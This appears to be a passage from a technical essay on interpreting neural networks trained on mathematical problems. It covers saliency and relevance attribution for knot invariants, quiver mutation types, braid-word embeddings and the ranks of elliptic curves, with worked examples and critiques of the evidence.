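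The data show that c must be at least 0.234, and Davies and colleagues think that 0.3 may be enough. The proof cuts the complement into tetrahedra, whose number is at most a constant times the right-hand side. It then uses them to build a surface whose edge is the knot and whose boundary winds around the knot about as often as the slope indicates. An older theorem computes the signature from any such surface, and the surface's complexity limits the error in replacing σ by half the slope. A second version of the theorem does not use the injectivity radius, but adds a correction for each short closed path that links the knot an odd number of times.

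The theorem doesn't explain the network's 78 percent accuracy. Since 2σ changes in steps of 4, the slope is certain to identify the signature only if it differs from 2σ by less than 2. Even with c = 0.3 and an injectivity radius of 1, the theorem guarantees this only for volumes below about 6.7, and most tabulated knots have much larger volumes. For the knot 12a52, half the slope is −9.3, so the nearest even number is −10, but the signature is −8.

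### Was a neural network necessary?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks that press reports, and to some extent the paper itself, exaggerated the network's role. He divides the project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two of them, training the network and reducing its inputs to three. The mathematicians chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. He also argues that a network with 200,000 parameters is an odd choice for a problem with twelve inputs, three of them relevant, and nearly three million examples. Since the slope alone predicts the signature with 78 percent accuracy, conventional statistics would probably have been enough. He exempts the paper's other result, in representation theory, where the inputs were graphs with up to 362,880 nodes.

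The best reply is that nobody could test the slope until someone had thought of it, and the simplest statistics would have missed two of the three quantities it combines. Reflecting a knot reverses the signs of σ and Re μ but leaves λ and Im μ unchanged. In a dataset where a knot and its mirror image are equally common, λ and Im μ are therefore uncorrelated with the signature. They matter only in combination with Re μ, and the network was able to learn such a combination without anyone specifying its form.

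That reply doesn't justify using a large network, because regression with products of inputs, or an ensemble of decision trees, can also detect combinations. Later experiments support Davis on this point. A conventional network with only 60 parameters reached about 80 percent accuracy, and a Kolmogorov–Arnold network with about 200 reached 81.6 percent. Davis's argument doesn't undermine the use of attribution as a source of hints, whatever the model.

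### Two rankings of the same inputs

The Kolmogorov–Arnold network gave a different ranking. It passed each of its 17 inputs through its own curve and added the results in a single hidden unit. The researchers judged an input's importance by the size of its curve. Re μ ranked first, well ahead of Im μ and λ, whereas Im μ had ranked above Re μ in the original network's saliencies. They also trained networks on Re μ alone and Im μ alone, which were right 65.0 percent and 43.8 percent of the time, respectively.

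These results don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Even for a network that computed the slope exactly, the saliencies would be

∂slope/∂a = λ(b² − a²) / (a² + b²)² and ∂slope/∂b = −2λab / (a² + b²)².

For the knot 6₁, these are 0.83 and −2.39, so a small change in Im μ has nearly three times the effect of an equal change in Re μ. For 12a52 they are −10.5 and 10.0, which makes the two parts almost equally important. In these units, Im μ has the larger derivative whenever μ makes an angle of between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees with the real axis, on either side. Yet the sign of the slope depends entirely on Re μ, so Re μ is much more informative on its own. (These are new calculations from the published values.)

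Correlated inputs are another source of disagreement. The area of the cusp torus is λ · Im μ, which is twice the cusp volume. The 17 inputs included the cusp volume, so a network can reconstruct Im μ from the cusp volume and λ. As with the duplicated feature in the first section, a trained network may use either source or a mixture. In a separate experiment on the same data, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks recovered this relation up to a constant. The published account gives the relation with Re μ instead of Im μ, but this must be a mistake, since Re μ can be negative, unlike a volume.

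The original saliencies also depend on how the features were scaled and on the loss. Davies and colleagues write that they divided each feature by its variance, rather than by its standard deviation as is usual. If that is literally what they did, widely spread features such as λ received inflated scores. The scores also average the derivative of the loss, which is close to zero when a classifier is confidently right, so they mostly reflect its behaviour on knots where it was unsure or wrong. Davies and colleagues averaged over ten retrainings, which reduces the effect of random starting weights but doesn't remove the effects of scaling and the loss.

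### The Jones polynomial and the volume

The second case uses the Jones polynomial J(q), an invariant that one can calculate from a drawing of a knot or link. Choose a direction along each loop and a crossing in the drawing. Let L₊ and L₋ be the versions in which that crossing is positive and negative, and let L₀ be the version in which the strands are cut and rejoined so that they no longer cross. Then

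q⁻¹J(L₊) − qJ(L₋) = (q^½ − q^−½) J(L₀),

and J is 1 for the unknot. Applied to a loop with a single twist, the rule gives −(q^½ + q^−½) for two separate circles. Applied to two linked circles, it gives −q^(5/2) − q^½. Changing one crossing of a trefoil produces an unknot, and cutting the crossing produces two linked circles, so a third application gives

J(trefoil) = q + q³ − q⁴.

The Jones polynomial belongs to an infinite family, the coloured Jones polynomials Jₙ, in which it is J₂. The volume conjecture says that the whole family determines the volume of a hyperbolic knot's complement:

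volume = limit, as n grows, of (2π/n) · log |Jₙ(e^(2πi/n))|.

The conjecture implies nothing about J₂ alone, but Jejjala, Kar and Parrikar (2019), in *Deep Learning the Hyperbolic Volume of a Knot*, trained a network to predict the volume from J₂. After training on a tenth of the data, the network reached 97.6 percent accuracy, defined as 100 percent minus the average relative error.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

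Craven, Jejjala and Kar (2020), in *Disentangling a Deep Learned Volume Formula*, set out to find what such a network uses. Their attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation, begins at the output with a total relevance of 1 and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the inputs. Suppose that unit j in one layer has activation aⱼ and feeds unit k in the next with weight Wⱼₖ, and that unit k also adds a fixed number bₖ, called its bias. With N units in the lower layer, the rule is

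Rⱼ = Σₖ [(aⱼWⱼₖ + bₖ/N) / (Σₗ aₗWₗₖ + bₖ)] · Rₖ.

The fraction is unit j's share of the total input to unit k, with the bias divided equally. The shares add up to 1, so the total relevance is the same in every layer.

A small example network has inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, hidden units h₁ = x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 2x₁ − x₂, and output h₁ + 2h₂. Both hidden units equal 3, so the output is 9.

1. The output receives 3 from h₁ and 6 from h₂, so their relevances are 1/3 and 2/3.
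2. Of the 3 in h₁, x₁ supplied 2 and x₂ supplied 1. They receive 2/9 and 1/9.
3. Of the 3 in h₂, x₁ supplied 4 and x₂ supplied −1. They receive 8/9 and −2/9.
4. The totals are 10/9 for x₁ and −1/9 for x₂, which add up to 1.

The output simplifies to 5x₁ − x₂, or 10 − 1, so each input's relevance equals the input times the output's derivative with respect to it, divided by the output. The same holds for any network without biases whose hidden units output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise, as the units in Craven and colleagues' networks do. The method therefore has the same trouble with correlated inputs as saliency, and its scores also depend on the size of the input.

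### A formula from one value of the polynomial

Craven, Jejjala and Kar applied the method to 18 new networks rather than to the original one, whose inputs were the polynomial's degrees and coefficients. They trained each new network on values of J at evenly spaced points on the unit circle, with a different spacing for each network. They displayed the relevances for ten knots at a time as coloured grids, picked the inputs that stood out and retrained on those alone. The average error hardly changed in most cases. With one set of points, it was 2.50 percent both before and after they cut the number of points from six to three.

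With the coarsest spacing, the value at e^(4πi/5) was enough for an error of about 3.7 percent, and its magnitude alone did equally well. The magnitude is a natural choice because reflecting a knot replaces q with 1/q, which on the unit circle leaves |J| unchanged, and reflection doesn't change the volume either. A plot of volume against magnitude looked like a logarithm. Fitting a curve of that shape to another point that had often stood out, e^(3πi/4), gave

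volume ≈ 6.20 · log(|J(e^(3πi/4))| + 6.77) − 0.94,

with an average error of 2.86 percent on all 1.7 million hyperbolic knots with up to 16 crossings. *Narrowing the Gap between Combinatorial and Hyperbolic Knot Invariants via Deep Learning* (2022) calls the formula's simplicity remarkable, given that the volume conjecture needs a limit over infinitely many polynomials.

In *Colored Jones Polynomials and the Volume Conjecture*, Hughes, Jejjala and colleagues (2025) have since trained a larger network on the same polynomials and other networks on J₃.

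| Predictor | Largest crossing number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| The average volume, for every knot | 16 | 11.97% |
| Fitted curve, J at −1 | 16 | 6.16% |
| Fitted curve, J at e^(3πi/4) | 16 | 2.86% |
| Network of 2019, whole polynomial | 15 | 2.45% |
| Network of 2025, whole polynomial | 16 | 1.65% |
| Network of 2025, J₃ (177,316 knots) | 15 | 0.40% |

The formula removes about three quarters of the error of a constant guess, but it works for typical knots in the table, not all of them. It cannot give a volume below 10.9, its value when J is zero. For the figure-eight knot, J(e^(3πi/4)) is 1 + √2, so the formula gives 12.8, but the true volume is 2.03. Such failures barely affect the average error because 82 percent of the knots have exactly 16 crossings and fewer than 1 percent have 13 or fewer. Craven, Jejjala and Kar expect the formula to work beyond their dataset because its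 three constants stabilized as they added knots. Their expectation is reasonable for knots resembling those with 16 crossings, but the stable constants are weak evidence about unusual families such as the twisted braids that refuted the first signature conjecture.

J₃ provides better evidence that the formula reflects real mathematics. Hughes and colleagues found that a formula using only the value of J₃ at e^(8πi/15) is nearly as accurate as their network. Both special points fit the pattern exp(2πi(n + 1)/(n(n + 2))), with n = 2 and n = 3, and they conjecture that the pattern continues. In the two examples they could test, the pattern gave a version of the volume conjecture that converges faster. No one has proved that the approximation holds for knots in general.

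### A relevant input that never varies

Six of the 18 networks received the value of J at e^(2πi/3), and Craven, Jejjala and Kar marked it as relevant in four of them. But the rule for crossings implies that J equals 1 at this point for every knot, so this input carries no information about the volume. For the trefoil, for example, q³ = 1 gives q + 1 − q = 1.

Relevance propagation can give such an input a high score, because a constant multiplied by a weight contributes to the output just as a bias does. The mistake may also have come from reading the grids by eye. In all 18 networks, the chosen points are those nearest to −1, with no gaps, so the useless value may have been included with its useful neighbours. The second explanation seems likelier, since J is also always 1 at q = 1 and that input was never chosen. In either case, successful retraining on the chosen inputs together couldn't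 reveal the mistake, because a useless input does no harm alongside useful ones. Retraining on each chosen input separately would have revealed it.

In a later check, they fitted the logarithmic curve at every angle from 0 to π and found the smallest error, 2.83 percent, at 2.3 radians, close to 3π/4. Below about π/2 the error was roughly 12 percent, no better than guessing a constant, and it rose to the same level in a narrow spike around 2π/3. They explain the spike using quantum field theory, but the fact that J is constant at 2π/3 is enough to account for it.

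The scan also tests more candidates than relevance propagation, which can rank only the inputs a network receives. Only two of the 18 networks received the value at e^(3πi/4). *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (Craven, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) gives a clearer example, where networks predict an integer invariant called ε from the Jones polynomial. Among five random complex numbers, relevance propagation picked one where the polynomial's value predicts ε with 82 percent accuracy. A search over a grid found another number that gives 96 percent accuracy, about the same as the whole polynomial.

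### What would show that a network uses the formula

The signature theorem and the volume formula are statements about knots, so evidence about the network has to come from the network itself. The theorem would still be true if the network that inspired it had worked differently, or if its 78 percent accuracy had come from a programming error.

Craven, Jejjala and Kar say that the nearly equal accuracy of the formula and the network is strong evidence that they found the function the network computes. But two predictors with average errors of 2.45 and 2.86 percent could differ from each other by up to 5.3 percent on average. The 2025 network must compute a different function from the formula. Its error is 1.2 percentage points lower, so its predictions must differ from the formula's by at least that much on average.

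They also point out that networks did almost as well without the polynomial's degrees, and equally well after a cyclic shift of its coefficients, neither of which affects |J(e^(3πi/4))|. However, sorting the coefficients by size also left performance largely unchanged. Sorting discards the power of q that belongs to each coefficient, so one can no longer calculate J(e^(3πi/4)) directly. A network might still estimate it from regular patterns in the coefficients, or predict the volume in another way. Good performance after a change of input therefore doesn't show that a network uses the formula.

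An intervention could test whether a trained network that takes the coefficients of J as input computes the formula. At q = e^(3πi/4), q⁴ = −1, so adding 1 to one coefficient and 1 to the coefficient four places further on leaves J(q) unchanged. Adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes the input vector by the same amount, but changes J(q) by a complex number of magnitude 2. If the network computes the formula, its output should stay the same after the first change and generally differ after the second. The altered coefficients may not belong to any knot, so a second test should use real knots with different polynomials but nearly equal |J(e^(3πi/4))|. If the network's predictions still vary within such a group and follow the true volumes, the network is using information that the formula leaves out.

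The twisted knots can test the signature network without artificial inputs. With each full twist of three parallel strands, half the slope falls by about 4.5 and the signature by about 4. If a network relies only on the slope, its error should therefore grow by about one step every four twists, in a predictable direction, as long as its answers stay within the range of signatures it was trained on. If the full network stays correct for longer, it must be using other inputs, perhaps the injectivity radius. Multiplying λ and μ by the same factor is a further check, because it leaves the slope unchanged.

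If the network passes these tests, its answers depend on the slope, but it might still reach them without computing the slope as a separate quantity. To check this, one could train a linear probe to read the slope from a hidden layer, then replace only the component the probe uses with the same component from another knot. If the network computes the slope and uses it, its answer should change to the signature that the second knot's slope predicts.

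## Quivers and braids: comparing hidden layers with known invariants

Many classification problems in mathematics are about whether a sequence of allowed moves can turn one object into another. Finding such a sequence settles the question, but proving that none exists usually requires an invariant, a property that the moves don't change. Researchers have trained networks on two such problems, one about diagrams of arrows called quivers and one about knots written as braids, and compared the hidden layers with known classifications and invariants.

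### Mutating a quiver

A quiver is a set of vertices with arrows between them. Two vertices may have several parallel arrows between them but never arrows in opposite directions, and no arrow returns to its own vertex. Mutation at a vertex k has three steps:

1. For every path i → k → j, add an arrow i → j.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches k.
3. Cancel opposite arrows in pairs until none are left.

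Mutating the quiver 1 → 2 → 3 at vertex 2 adds an arrow 1 → 3 for the path through 2, then reverses the arrows at 2 to give 2 → 1 and 3 → 2. The result is a directed triangle, 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. A second mutation at 2 adds 3 → 1, which cancels 1 → 3, and reversing the arrows at 2 again restores the original quiver.

In a triangle with two parallel arrows on each side, however, four paths lead from 1 to 3 through 2, so mutating at 2 adds four arrows from 1 to 3. Two of them cancel the existing arrows from 3 to 1, and two remain. The new quiver is the same triangle with its arrows reversed, so no sequence of mutations can remove the cycle.

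Two quivers are mutation equivalent if mutations can turn one into the other, up to renumbering the vertices. No known algorithm decides this for every pair, as Armstrong-Williams, Hirst and colleagues (2026) note in *Mutation-acyclicity in rank four is decidable but not semialgebraic*. But for some classes, theorems give a quick test. Type A consists of the quivers equivalent to a path, and type D of those equivalent to a path with a fork at one end. Dagfinn Vatne proved in 2010 that every type D quiver contains one of four motifs, with type A pieces attached: a fork, two triangles that share an arrow, a directed four-cycle, or a directed central cycle that may have triangles on its sides.

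### A network that sorts quivers by type

In *Machines and Mathematical Mutations* (2025), He, Jenne and colleagues trained a graph neural network to sort quivers into six types. The network keeps a list of 32 numbers for each vertex, and each of its four layers updates every vertex's list using its neighbours' lists. It learned from about 70,000 quivers with at most 10 vertices and was right on 99.2 percent of about 160,000 quivers with 11 vertices, so it can't have scored this well by memorizing quivers. Always giving the most common answer would score about 40 percent.

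The network's learned rule differs from the exact classification. Accuracy fell from 99.6 percent at 12 vertices to 89.1 percent at 20, even though these larger quivers were at most six mutations away from a standard diagram. He and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's depth. With four layers, information travels only four steps, too few to follow a long cycle.

They looked for the arrows behind each answer with PGExplainer, an attribution method that trains a second network to give every arrow a weight between 0 and 1. The second network tries to minimise

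(change in the answer when the weights scale the arrows) + 2.5 · (sum of the weights) + 0.1 · (penalty for unequal weights on adjacent arrows).

In the published type D examples, the highest weights fell mostly on Vatne's motif. Some also fell at the opposite end of the quiver. A network needs information from that end to distinguish type D from type D̃, whose standard diagram has a fork at both ends.

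He and colleagues then removed the highlighted arrows from all 32,066 type D test quivers, expecting the network to answer "A" if it recognised type D by its motif.

| Answer after removal | Quivers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14,916 | 46.5% |
| E | 14,238 | 44.4% |
| D (unchanged) | 2,581 | 8.0% |
| Ã or D̃ | 331 | 1.0% |

The network's answer changed for 92 percent of the quivers, so it does depend on these arrows. But fewer than half the answers changed in the expected way. He and colleagues suspect that many altered quivers were unlike anything in the training data and that the network tends to label such inputs E, the only class in training with infinitely many quivers of a given size. They don't report what happens when the same number of random arrows is removed, which might change the answer nearly as often. A cleaner intervention would move one arrow from the fork's centre to the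 tip of its other branch, turning the fork into a longer path and giving a type A quiver of the same size.

### Clusters in the third layer

The hidden layers seemed to support the same interpretation. When He and colleagues plotted the third layer's output for type D quivers, the points formed groups that matched Vatne's four subtypes. A linear classifier separated the subtypes with 99.7 percent accuracy, although the training labels didn't distinguish them. The layer retains information about which motif a quiver contains, but later layers may not use it. The task doesn't require them to, since all four subtypes have the same correct answer. He and colleagues don't report a comparison with a randomly weighted network, which might also separate forks from four-cycles because their local patterns of arrows differ.

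They then used the clusters to study type D̃, for which they knew of no such classification. Mutations can change the two ends of a D̃ quiver independently, so any two of Vatne's motifs can occur together, which gives ten paired types. The remaining quivers formed two clusters in the third layer. Examples from one cluster had a single central cycle, and examples from the other had two. From these examples, He and colleagues identified eight further types and conjectured that the list of 18 was complete.

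Their proof, which doesn't involve the network, shows that mutations lead from every type on the list to the standard D̃ diagram, and that mutating any quiver on the list at any vertex gives another quiver on the list. Since mutations from the standard diagram reach every D̃ quiver, the list is complete. After circulating the manuscript, they learned that Thilo Henrich had already proved an equivalent result in 2011, in different terms. The network had sorted the examples usefully, whether or not its answers depended on the number of central cycles.

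### Later work on quivers

In *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, Howard, Qi and Silva (2026) repeated the experiment on a small scale. They trained the same kind of network on 800 quivers of types A and D with 7 or 8 vertices, and it correctly classified 99 of 100 quivers with 9 vertices. They didn't investigate how it tells the types apart. *Learning to Trace Seiberg Dualities* (2026) describes a network that instead predicts which vertex to mutate first on the way from one quiver to another. (Seiberg duality is the counterpart of mutation in physics.) If following its predictions leads to the target quiver, the sequence of mutations proves that the two quivers are equivalent, regardless of how the network made those predictions.

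A third line of work asks whether mutations can remove all directed cycles from a quiver. For a directed triangle with x, y and z parallel arrows on its sides, the answer is "no" exactly when

x, y, z ≥ 2 and x² + y² + z² − xyz ≤ 4.

The triangle of double arrows gives 12 − 8 = 4, so it just meets the condition. In *Machine Learning Mutation-Acyclicity of Quivers*, Armstrong-Williams, Hirst and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on the same question for quivers with four vertices. Some were support vector machines, which here separate the two classes by a polynomial equation. The researchers hoped the fitted polynomials would suggest a similar criterion.

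Their 2026 paper proves that no such criterion exists. Armstrong-Williams and colleagues construct four-vertex quivers Q(t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …, whose numbers of arrows depend linearly on t. Mutations can remove the cycles from Q(t) when t is even but not when t is odd. Any polynomial in the numbers of arrows becomes a polynomial in t, and its sign stops changing once t is large enough. Any finite set of polynomial tests therefore eventually gives the same answer for odd and even t.

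The argument also covers every fixed neural network whose units output their total input when it is positive and zero otherwise, because the network's decision depends on finitely many linear inequalities. However accurate such a network is on a sample, it must fail on some other four-vertex quivers. The same paper shows that a finite search always settles the question for four vertices, but that search needs more steps as the number of arrows grows, while a network does a fixed amount of computation.

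### Writing a knot as a braid

A braid consists of strands that run side by side and cross one another. It can be written as a list of integers, called a word, in which i means that the strand in position i crosses over the next one and −i means that it crosses under. Joining the start of each position to the end of the same position gives a knot or a link, and every knot can be made this way. With two strands, the word (1, 1, 1) gives a trefoil.

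Many words give the same knot. Besides cancelling i against a neighbouring −i, four moves leave the knot unchanged:

- swap neighbouring letters whose strands don't overlap, such as 1 and 3;
- replace (i, i + 1, i) by (i + 1, i, i + 1);
- move a letter from one end of the word to the other;
- add a new strand and a single crossing that attaches it.

For example, adding a strand turns (1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 1, 2). Moving the first letter to the end gives (1, 1, 2, 1), and replacing the last three letters, (1, 2, 1), with (2, 1, 2) gives (1, 2, 1, 2), which still represents the trefoil. Two words represent the same knot exactly when a sequence of these moves connects them.

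Halverson and Ruehle (2025), in *Learning Topological Invariance*, trained networks to recognise such words without giving them any knot invariants. A typical dataset had 50,000 knots with 20 words each, all 30 letters long. Random moves had scrambled each knot's original word into the others. One group of small networks turned each word w into a vector f(w), called its embedding. If cₖ is the average embedding of the words for knot k, one of the losses they used was

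average of ‖f(w) − cₖ‖² + λ · Σ max(κ − ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖, 0).

The first term pulls the words for a knot together, and the second pushes the averages for different knots at least κ apart.

They also trained transformers to rewrite all the words for a knot as the same word. After training on data with ten scrambling moves, a transformer produced a word for a knot with the correct hyperbolic volume in 92.4 percent of tests. Different knots rarely share a volume, so nearly all of these words probably represented the right knot.

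In the trained networks, words for the same knot formed clusters. But a transformer with random weights, which never output the right volume, also grouped the words by knot. Halverson and Ruehle explain that a few scrambling moves leave much of a word unchanged, and similar words produce similar activations. In a longer training run, an overtrained version of the transformer had tighter clusters than an earlier version but was less accurate. Tight clusters are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned topology.

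### Rebuilding an embedding from an invariant

To find out which invariants the networks had learned, Halverson and Ruehle trained further networks, called students. Each student received one known invariant of a knot and was trained to reproduce the first network's embedding, reduced to its main directions of variation. They scored the students by mean squared error. As a baseline, they trained another student on the braid word itself.

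| Student's input | Embedding of the small networks | Embedding of the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Braid word (baseline) | Almost no error | Lowest error |
| Goeritz matrix | Best of the invariants | Almost as good as the baseline |
| Knot Floer homology | Partial success | Much worse than the Goeritz matrix |
| Jones polynomial | Partial success | Little or no success |
| Alexander polynomial | Little or no success | Little or no success |

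Knot Floer homology is a table of whole numbers that determines the Alexander polynomial. The small networks also had partial success with volume and some other single-number invariants. The ranking held up when Halverson and Ruehle changed the small networks' design and retrained the first networks. They took this as a sign that the transformer builds its embedding from the Goeritz matrix and does not use the knot polynomials.

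This conclusion has a problem because the Goeritz matrix depends on how the knot is drawn, so it is not itself a knot invariant. The matrix is built by colouring the regions of a knot drawing like a chessboard and giving each region of one colour a row and a column. The entry for two different regions counts the crossings where they meet, with signs, and the diagonal entries are chosen so that every row adds up to zero. Deleting one row and its matching column gives the reduced matrix. In the usual drawing of the trefoil, one choice of colour gives the single entry 3, while the other gives a matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2), up to sign. Both have determinant 3, and the absolute value of the determinant is an invariant.

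Halverson and Ruehle computed the Goeritz matrix from the braid words, so the matrix may have succeeded because it preserves much of the word. This is a particular concern for the transformer, because its embedding came from the layer just before the output and so nearly determines the output word. That word is an arbitrary choice among many for the same knot, and a student given only a true invariant could not determine which one was chosen. One could check this by computing the matrix from a different, heavily scrambled word for the same knot. If the student then failed, its earlier success had depended on the original word.

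### What a successful student proves

A student does the reverse of a probe, predicting the hidden layer's embedding from the invariant. If it succeeds, the invariant contains enough information to determine the embedding, at least on these knots. The embedding need not contain the invariant, because the student may use only a small part of its input. The baseline illustrates this, as the braid word gives the lowest error because it contains all the information about the knot.

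A large student error is just as easy to misread. If one part of an embedding depends on the Alexander polynomial and another part depends on something else, a student given only the polynomial would get the second part wrong and have a large error, even though the network used the polynomial. Halverson and Ruehle's results therefore don't show that the networks ignore the Alexander polynomial. A probe for its coefficients would at least show whether they are present in the embeddings.

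This also makes one result that puzzled them less surprising. They expected the Alexander polynomial to do better because knot Floer homology determines it, and because its value at −1 is, up to sign, the determinant of the reduced Goeritz matrix. But the homology contains more information than the polynomial, so it can do well even when the polynomial doesn't. The Goeritz matrix shares only one number with the polynomial, and the embedding may depend on other features of the matrix.

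An invariant can also rebuild an embedding because it correlates with what the network uses. The small networks' embeddings varied in only one or two directions. If one of these directions roughly tracked a knot's complexity, many invariants would partly rebuild the embeddings, because volume, genus and the size of polynomial coefficients tend to grow with complexity.

Halverson and Ruehle didn't intervene on a hidden layer to test any of these explanations. They suggest subtracting the students' reconstructions from the embedding to isolate what the known invariants can't explain, but they haven't done so systematically. In a separate experiment, they added random noise to the activations of a transformer that turns Jones polynomials into braid words, looking for a knot other than the unknot with Jones polynomial 1, and found none. A more direct test of the Goeritz explanation would replace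 the transformer's final embedding with the student's reconstruction and check whether the output is still the right knot. This would show whether the reconstruction preserves the information the transformer needs to produce the right knot, which mean squared error doesn't measure.

### Easy and hard invariants

In *On the Learnability of Knot Invariants*, Lindsay and Ruehle (2025) trained separate networks to predict 14 invariants of the roughly 13,000 knots with up to 13 crossings. They compared five ways of representing a knot. Braid words worked best overall, and coordinates in space were never the best.

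| Invariant | Result |
|---|---|
| Hyperbolic volume and two lengths on the cusp | Average error within about 1% |
| Genus in three and four dimensions | Almost 80% correct from braid words |
| Signature, and the invariants s and τ | About 70% correct from braid words |
| Determinant | Close to always guessing the commonest value |
| Arf invariant | About 50% correct, no better than guessing |

The determinant takes 286 different values in this dataset, so many values have very few examples. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the network's difficulty with the Arf invariant, which is either 0 or 1, with both values about equally common. The Arf invariant is also easy to compute, since it is 0 if the determinant leaves remainder 1 or 7 on division by 8, and 1 if the remainder is 3 or 5. So an invariant can be easy for an algorithm to compute but hard for a network to learn from examples,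 as with remainders in the squarefree experiments.

Lindsay and Ruehle's conclusion that no network learned the Arf invariant is slightly too strong. A transformer with about 2.5 million parameters reached 62 percent accuracy without careful tuning. If its test set was the usual tenth of the data, about 1,300 knots, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so chance can hardly explain a result 12 points above 50 percent. Lindsay and Ruehle suspect the dataset is too small for a transformer.

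### Comparing networks by their saliency

Lindsay and Ruehle also asked whether networks trained on related invariants learn related functions. For each knot K and invariant i, they computed the saliency vector gᵢ(K), which here keeps the signs of the derivatives with respect to the letters of the braid word. The similarity of two networks is the average over the test knots of

gᵢ(K) · gⱼ(K) / (‖gᵢ(K)‖ ‖gⱼ(K)‖),

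which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A second measure uses the sets Sᵢ and Sⱼ of knots that the networks get wrong:

(number of knots in both sets) / (number in Sᵢ + number in Sⱼ).

This is 0.5 when the sets are identical. Both measures showed strong similarity between the networks for the signature, s and τ, and a clear link with the network for the four-dimensional genus.

The result is almost inevitable, because s = 2τ for every knot in the dataset. The networks for s and τ therefore had to sort the knots into the same classes under different names. The signature equals −s for about 95 percent of the knots, so its network had nearly the same task. The comparison helps check that the measures can detect similar networks, but it gives little evidence that the networks learned a relation between the invariants.

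The error measure also needs a baseline. Two networks that are each wrong on 30 percent of knots, independently of each other, would score 0.09/0.6 = 0.15. They would score higher if some knots were harder for every network. The saliencies have a different weakness, because they treat the letters as continuous quantities even though a braid's crossings are numbered only with integers.

The roughly 5 percent of knots whose signature differs from −s would be more informative, because the two networks should give different answers on them. The dataset has no comparable knots for s and τ, which disagree only on some knots with more than 13 crossings.

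## Ranks of elliptic curves: from saliency curves to single neurons

Halverson and Ruehle compared whole layers with known invariants. For elliptic curves, researchers have tracked saliency during training and tried to describe what a single neuron computes.

An elliptic curve is given by an equation y² = x³ + ax + b, where a and b are rational and the cubic has no repeated root. Its rational points are the solutions in which x and y are both fractions, plus one point at infinity. We can get new rational points from known ones by drawing the line through two of them (or the tangent at one), finding where it meets the curve again, and reflecting that point in the x-axis.

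On y² = x³ − 16x + 16, the tangent at (0, 4) leads to (4, 4). The line through those two points leads to (−4, −4), and further steps give (8, −20), (1, −1), (24, 116) and so on without end. Every rational point on this curve, apart from the point at infinity, is one of these points or the reflection of one. A curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to reach all its rational points, leaving aside a finite set of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. A curve with finitely many rational points has rank 0, and most curves have rank 0 or 1. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026 that the record rank was at least 32, and that nobody knows whether there is an upper limit.

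### Why the rank is hard to compute

*Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (Koymans and Pagano, 2026) states that no known algorithm provably computes the rank of every curve. Finding independent points gives a lower bound. Descent gives upper bounds by computing a finite group, called a Selmer group, for each whole number n ≥ 2. The two bounds often meet, but nobody has proved that they always do.

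Voight (2026), in *Experiments and expectations in computational algebra*, gives the example of the elliptic curve y² = x³ + 181347x + 893478390. Descent with n = 2 showed that the rank was between 0 and 3, and n = 4 narrowed this to 0 or 1. The software found no point that would show the rank was 1. Voight then used the curve's sign, which is either +1 or −1 and which software can compute. The parity conjecture says that the rank is even when the sign is +1 and odd when it is −1. Here the sign is −1, so the rank should be 1.

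The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture would provide a general method. It concerns the curve's L-function L(E, s), which combines information about the curve modulo every prime. The conjecture is that the rank equals the analytic rank, the order to which L(E, s) vanishes at s = 1. Victor Kolyvagin completed the proof for curves of analytic rank 0 or 1 (*A p-part Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer Formula over Totally Imaginary Quadratic Extension*, 2026).

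An internal OpenAI model has since gone further. OpenAI introduced a large collection of the model's results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* in October 2026. Chen (2026) applies one of them in *On the algebraic and analytic ranks of the twin-prime elliptic curve y² = x(x−2)(x−p)*. It uses the Selmer corank, an upper bound on the rank that combines the Selmer groups for all powers of 2. If the corank is 0 or 1, it equals both the rank and the analytic rank. The result does not cover corank 2, which Chen cannot exclude for some of the twin-prime curves. The conjecture as a whole remains open. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, discusses the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem but reports no progress on this conjecture.

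The ranks of the curves in the experiments below are much easier to determine. Databases list their analytic ranks, and when the analytic rank is 0 or 1, it equals the true rank by Kolyvagin's theorem. If a curve is known to have rank 0 or 1, its sign alone determines which. Bujanović, Kazalicki and Novak (2024) remark in *Murmurations of Mestre-Nagao sums* that networks did worst at this distinction, which is easy for people.

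### Traces and the Mestre–Nagao sum

The networks see a curve through its Frobenius traces. For a prime p, count the solutions of the equation modulo p, add 1 for the point at infinity, and call the total #E(p). The trace is

a_p = p + 1 − #E(p).

Modulo 3, the curve y² = x³ − 16x + 16 becomes y² = x³ − x + 1. The right-hand side is 1 for every x, so y can be 1 or 2. That gives six solutions, or seven points including the point at infinity, so a₃ = 4 − 7 = −3. The trace a_p is at most 2√p in absolute value, so researchers usually divide it by 2√p to get an input between −1 and 1. At a few "bad" primes, the equation degenerates and a_p is −1, 0 or 1. The conductor N, a whole number built from the bad primes, roughly measures how complicated the curve is.

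Curves with many rational points tend to have many points modulo p as well, and so negative traces. Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer first stated their conjecture in this form, linking point counts modulo primes to the rank, as *Products of point counts of higher genus curves over finite fields* (2026) explains. The Mestre–Nagao sum turns the tendency into one number:

S(B) = (1/log B) · Σ a_p log p / p, over the good primes p below B.

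The weights log p / p come from the L-function, which is a product over primes, so its logarithm is a sum over primes. Near s = 1, the derivative of that logarithm is roughly −Σ a_p log p / pˢ, plus a correction from squared terms. If the L-function vanishes to order r at s = 1, the derivative also behaves like r/(s − 1). Equating the two suggests that S(B) approaches ½ − r, where the ½ comes from the squared terms. If the limit exists, a theorem confirms this value. S(B) should settle near ½ for rank 0 and near −½ for rank 1.

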